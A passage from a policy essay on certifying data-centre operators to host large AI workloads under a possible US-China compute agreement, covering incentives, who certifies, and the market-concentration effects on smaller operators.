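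Certification would concentrate large AI workloads among fewer operators rather than in fewer buildings. Only companies that met standards for record-keeping, security and access could host these workloads, but they could do so at any number of sites. The rescinded US AI Diffusion Rule had a version of this. Cloud providers seeking authorisation in many countries had to submit a plan for limiting Chinese equipment in their data centres and supply chains, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*. A compute agreement could instead require daily allocation records, sealed meters and inspection clauses in every customer's contract.

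Governments could also make certification attractive rather than compulsory. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes "Special Compute Zones" for clusters of at least five gigawatts. Under the proposal, the government would help finance power plants and speed up permits, and companies would commit in return to invest in security. The zones are meant to protect American technology, but a government could also require declarations and inspections in exchange for the same help. Companies would then put new capacity in sites built for verification while older leases ran out, although this could take a decade or more.

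It also matters who grants certification. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai criticises an American export rule under which projects buying more than 1,000 chips would probably need prior approval from the US government. It objects that applicants would have to disclose sensitive commercial information, including the data centre's purpose, in what would be largely "one-way transparency". A joint certifying body with access to sites in both China and the US would partly address this objection, but companies would still have to trust it with their secrets.

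Strict standards would favour large companies, which can spread the cost over more chips. Five companies already own most of the world's AI computing, and certification could increase their share. If Operator C could not afford to qualify, its tenants would have to move about 94 racks and 4.2 megawatts of load to Operators A and B. Firm F would keep its 1,000 chips but might have to house them with a competitor. A cheaper certificate for halls that only rent out space could prevent this, as long as Operator C kept an exact count of its tenants' chips and could open every cage.
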